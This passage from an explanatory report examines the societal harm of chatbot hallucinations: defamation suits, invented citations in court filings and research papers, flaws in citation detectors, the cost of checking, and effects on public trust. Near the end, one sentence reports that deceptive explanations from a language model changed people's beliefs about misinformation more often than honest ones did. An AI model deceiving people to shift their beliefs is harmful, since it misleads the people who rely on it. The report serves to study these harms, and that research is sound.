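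The defamation claimants are also unusual. Walters hosts a national radio show, and Starbuck had already sued Meta over its chatbot before he sued Google. He later dropped that case. Public figures attract more searches and have more reason to search for themselves, but American law makes it harder for them than for private citizens to win, so their success rate would be a poor guide to the merits of other people's complaints.

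Published decisions leave out private settlements, and many allegations in current lawsuits are still unproven. The judges in *Keene* and *Starbuck* let the claims proceed without deciding whether Google was liable. Invented citations in lawyers' filings are better documented, because opposing lawyers and judges can look up each case and find that it does not exist.

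## Evidence and arguments about harm to society

The argument that hallucinations harm society is about their combined effect when millions of people get answers from the same few models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make an influential version of this argument in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They use the term *careless speech* for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain small inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be too minor to notice, let alone sue over, but they fear that together these errors will gradually degrade shared knowledge and make it more uniform. They want the law to require providers to reduce such errors.

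The full argument has six steps:

1. Very many people use chatbots, so even a low error rate produces a large number of false answers.
2. Nothing in a false answer marks it as false, so many people accept it.
3. A single model can give the same error to everyone who asks.
4. Some errors enter court filings, research papers and other records that people later rely on.
5. Other people then have to spend time checking those records.
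6. People who know that fabrications are common may come to distrust true information as well.

Chatbots plainly have very many users, and the experiments on overreliance showed that people often accept wrong answers.

An error is harder to correct when a chatbot repeats it to everyone. Suppose that 1,000 people ask the same question and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about ten people get a wrong answer, and they may find out when they compare answers with the others. If the model gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Comparing answers then only seems to confirm the error. The average is ten wrong answers in both cases. Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. One gave three different birthdays for Kalai, but in late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all still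 named Francis as the current pope, although he had died.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings, most of them fake citations. To be included, a decision must find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material, and an allegation alone is not enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI.

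The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The database contained 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About two thirds are American. In October, the software vendor Vaquill reported that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then in the database were American. Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is better because its court records are easier to access.

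The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models. However, decisions can take months to reach the database. Judging by these quarterly figures, courts had issued roughly 1,630 of the decisions now in the database by 17 May, but it listed about 175 fewer at the time. Late additions of that size could erase much of the apparent fall between the second and third quarters.

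Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts, since there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The database is not enough to confirm this, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI or how many fake citations judges missed. AI use is certainly high. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If filings with fake citations really are falling while use grows, either the tools or the checking must have improved.

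Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, says that many Americans cannot afford a lawyer and turn to free or cheap AI tools, which then damage their cases. Lawyers make the same mistake. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Lee (2026) notes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

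Penalties for citing fictitious legal authorities vary widely. A court in Western Australia dismissed a self-represented man's appeal but did not penalise him for citing them. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Fake citations usually don't influence a ruling, since somebody noticed them in every case in the database. But in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge in Georgia signed an order that relied on two non-existent cases, and the appeals court threw it out. Even a ruling that only discusses a fake case puts the case's name into legal databases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the research service Westlaw therefore adds a notice to such rulings, usually within a day or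 two, that the citations did not come from the court.

False descriptions of real cases are harder to find than invented ones. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted revising a brief with AI without checking its citations. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. A fall in fake citations may therefore overstate how much accuracy has improved.

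### Counting invented references in research

Research papers allow much larger counts than court filings, because software can look up millions of references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and a sample of PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. Their software searched for each title in two scholarly indexes, removed references to non-academic sources, and looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

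Some genuine references always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues did not treat every failure as an invention. They estimated the share of invented references in month $t$ as

$$h_t=u_t-u_0 ,$$

where $u_t$ is the share of references without a match that month and $u_0$ is the share before chatbots came into wide use. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law). If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

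The subtraction removes constant matching error, but genuine references might also have become harder to match. If authors started citing more works that the indexes do not cover, and this raised the share of unmatched references by 0.1 percentage points, it would explain more than a third of the excess in PubMed Central. Still, the excess was higher in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

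Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited references in PubMed Central for *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*. Their software compared 97.1 million references with the records listed under their PubMed identification numbers, and a language model screened out formatting differences. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

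Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. This is probably partly because the *Lancet* audit skipped the 23% of references with no PubMed number, and an invented paper would normally have none. The audit's count is therefore best treated as a minimum. Zhao's estimate covers more kinds of reference but depends on the baseline staying stable.

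Invented references are also becoming more common in conference papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 SIGCSE conference proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

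The increase came while models were getting better at citing. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the model invented 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedics, although only 49% were correct in every detail. An earlier test of GPT-4o found that it invented nearly 20% of its references on mental health. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but growing use of the models could easily outweigh an improvement of this size. Papers also take months to publish, so those from early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of 2025. Any benefit from newer models would show up later in journals than in court filings.

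### What the detectors get wrong

Invented references are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections, as with the detector for customer service errors. If 14 of every 10,000 references are invented, and a detector catches them all but also flags 1% of the genuine ones, only about one in eight of the references it flags will be invented.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a much worse failure in his own work. In January 2026 he reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader's question, he checked again using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. The extraction had removed spaces, so his software had joined web addresses to genuine identification numbers and treated table fragments as references. None of the 939 citations he had first flagged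 was fabricated.

The second check found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of them combined pieces of real publications, such as a real system's name with invented authors and a plausible journal. Two carried the correct identification number of the paper they distorted, so a tool that checked only whether the number existed would not have flagged them.

Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that the company Grounded AI scanned more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and ranked them by risk. Journalists at *Nature* then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that seemed not to exist, 22 were false alarms and 13 remained unclear. If the rate of 65 in the 4,000 or so publications scanned held for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would have an invalid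 reference.

| | Material searched | Result | Known detection errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references | 0.21–1.91% invented in August 2025 | Baseline may have shifted |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references | 4,046 invented | About 9% of flags wrong; misses not measured |
| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 publications | 65 with an invalid reference | 22 of the top 100 were false alarms |
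| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers | 30 references in 14 papers | 434 of 464 candidates not confirmed |
| İlter, second check | 9,012 references | 13 invented | Four more unresolved |

In all the results, invented references are a small share of the total and their number has risen sharply, but estimates of that number differ by more than a factor of ten.

### From one document to the next

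Screening stops some invented references. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found a much higher rate of invented references in rejected manuscripts than in accepted ones, but they estimate that 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

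Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that its tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in publications, which suggests that journals catch most of them. This and Zhao and colleagues' finding can both be true, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals eventually published. Their figure leaves out papers that journals rejected for their references or other faults.

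Invented references also appear in official documents. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that a US government report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. Later that year, the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with fabricated references and an invented quotation from a judgment. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five such cases that embarrassed governments. Outsiders happened to notice these errors, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. The rate is also unknown for published news. Audits have found chatbot errors there, and Techdirt describes a site that quoted five non-existent staff members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months.

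A steady flow of errors does not by itself degrade knowledge over time. If 0.3% of each year's new references are invented, their number grows every year, but so does the number of genuine ones, and the share stays at about 0.3%. The gradual decline that Wachter and colleagues predict requires errors to multiply. Suppose that authors and language models copy each invented reference into $r$ later papers on average, and that each copy is itself copied at the same rate. If $r$ is less than 1, then $n$ original inventions eventually produce

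$$\frac{n}{1-r}$$

false references in all. At $r=0.2$, copying adds only 25%. At $r=0.8$, it multiplies the total by five, and at 1 or above the total grows without limit.

Nobody has measured $r$. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only as citations in other papers, so the conditions for copying exist. They also warn that developers train new models on the same open collections of papers. İlter considers copying an open question and suggests tracing it through the distinctive mistakes in individual references.

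Zhao's study offers better support for the claim that careless speech makes knowledge more uniform. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent researchers. Language models may therefore concentrate attention on researchers who are already well known, even when every reference is real.

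The harm an invented reference does depends on its role in the paper. One article on a surgical technique, in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated, could badly mislead a surgeon who relied on it. But 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably incidental. Review articles are more worrying because doctors use them as summaries of the evidence. Their fabrication rate was also 57% higher than that of other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Topaz's claim that the problem directly affects patients through clinical guidelines is plausible, but the audit did not trace any treatment decision to a fabricated reference.

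### Who pays for the checking

An author can generate a fake reference in seconds, but an editor may need several minutes to establish that it does not exist. Before the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to check. Students who checked claims to test HalluHard's grader needed about five minutes per claim. At that rate, checking the 9,000 flagged citations would take about 750 hours.

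Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references. Such rejections keep errors out of print but take time that editors could have spent on honest work. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Those tickets reflect the growing volume of papers in general, so fabrications account for only an unknown part of the work.

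Institutions have begun to put the burden of checking AI output back on authors. arXiv now suspends authors for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to non-existent papers. Its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that testing and installing detection tools takes a lot of work because the tools soon become outdated. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

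Publishers have been slower to deal with papers already in print. They had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers when the audit ended in February, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The medical editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, since authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz favors correcting papers whose fabricated references are incidental and retracting those that rely on them.

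Resnik and Hosseini make a similar distinction in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*. A review uses the papers it cites as its data, so inventing one can amount to inventing data. This distinction seems fairer than automatic retraction, which would discard sound experiments because of one careless sentence in an introduction. But someone would have to judge the role of each reference, which would add even more work to the checking.

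Automatic checks before peer review would take less work than manual ones, and several publishers are testing them. But they mainly check whether a cited source exists, so someone still has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

### Trust in true information

The evidence that fabrications reduce trust in true information is much weaker. In BBC research that accompanied the EBU study, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. This suggests a broadcaster could lose trust over mistakes it did not make. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and the survey did not measure whether they stopped believing accurate reports.

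In a comment on a Retraction Watch article, a peer reviewer described keeping a private list of authors and journals they no longer trusted because of fake references. Such distrust is reasonable if the journals are careless, but it becomes harmful when it spreads to careful authors who publish in them.

Surveys of trust also measure something different from surveys of reliance, because someone who distrusts chatbots may still use one to meet a deadline. In the 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 46% of people across 47 countries said they were willing to trust AI, while 66% of employees said they had relied on its output without checking it. The second figure may be too low, because people overstate how much they check, and neither figure shows whether people now know less.

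In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues found that common measures against misinformation made people more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones. Publicity about hallucinations could also reduce trust, so a fall in trust would not prove that the hallucinations themselves caused it.

### Reasons to expect less harm

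Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already holds far more false content than anyone could read, and a small minority who seek it out account for most of its consumption. Demand therefore limits how much of it people consume, and adding to the supply will change little. They expect better quality to matter little too, because people who make misinformation could already produce convincing fakes and often succeed with crude ones. They also find little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals would persuade many more people, and producers of reliable information can use the same tools.

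This argument fits propaganda better than hallucination. Someone who asks a chatbot about a returns policy wants the truth and gets a falsehood by accident, so a lack of demand for falsehoods doesn't protect them. But the demand for truth also gives companies a reason to improve their products. On AA-Omniscience, the error rate of Anthropic's leading model fell from 31% to 12% in about a year, on a newer set of questions. Accidental errors are also scattered over many subjects, so they are less likely to change an election than a campaign that repeats one false story.

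Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with about 2,200 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, so an ordinary conversation might have less effect. However, in an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025), deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

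Critics of the careless-speech argument can also point to the faults of the sources that chatbots replace. Reviews cited in the *Lancet* letter found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles, mostly slips and misquotations by people. That rate is far above any estimate of invented references, though a wrong page number does less harm than a citation to a paper that never existed. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. But in the British medical experiment, people using chatbots named fewer relevant conditions than the control group did.

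The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what chatbots replace and whether the harm from their errors will grow. Careless speech is a serious threat if chatbots displace better sources and their errors spread faster than people correct them. If chatbots mostly replace guesswork and poor web pages, and their error rates continue to fall, they could improve public knowledge despite producing millions of false statements.

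### What a 1% error rate adds up to

Suppose that people ask chatbots one billion factual questions a day and that 1% of the answers contain a significant error. This is an optimistic rate, because the best model in OpenAI's 2025 chart made a major error in 4.8% of its answers. If $N$ is the number of answers, $e$ the error rate, $c$ the share of answers that people check, and $d$ the chance that a check exposes an error, the number of wrong answers that people accept is

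$$F=N\,e\,(1-c\,d).$$

This assumes that people accept every wrong answer that checking doesn't catch, although some people would reject it anyway. In the 2024 experiment, participants opened a source for roughly a third of the answers. In the 2025 experiment, people who opened a source when the chatbot was wrong answered correctly 37% of the time. Using 37% for $d$ overstates the benefit of checking, because some of them would have answered correctly without opening a source.

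| Share of answers checked | Chance that a check exposes an error | Wrong answers accepted per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 10 million |
| 33% | 37% | 8.8 million |
| 90% | 37% | 6.7 million |
| 90% | 90% | 1.9 million |

Checking answers at the rates seen in the experiments removes only about an eighth of the errors. Widespread checking removes many more if the checks are good, but each check becomes less worthwhile as chatbots improve. If 1% of answers are wrong and checking a wrong answer has a 37% chance of exposing the error, a person has to check about 270 answers to catch one mistake, which takes four and a half hours at one minute per check. If 20% of answers are wrong, catching one takes about 14 minutes. It is therefore understandable that people check less when a chatbot is usually right.

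The harm also depends on which answers people check. Suppose that 1% of answers, or ten million a day, could cause serious harm if wrong, and that 100,000 of those are wrong. If people checked exactly those ten million answers, and each check had a 90% chance of exposing any error, 10,000 serious errors would remain. If people instead spread the same number of checks at random across all answers, about 99,000 would remain.

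The net effect depends on what people would have done without a chatbot. If chatbots are wrong 1% of the time, and people check them as often as they would have checked other sources, then chatbots halve the number of false answers people accept if those sources are wrong 2% of the time. They double it if the sources are wrong 0.5% of the time. For questions people would never have asked otherwise, chatbots add to both the false and the correct answers that people accept.
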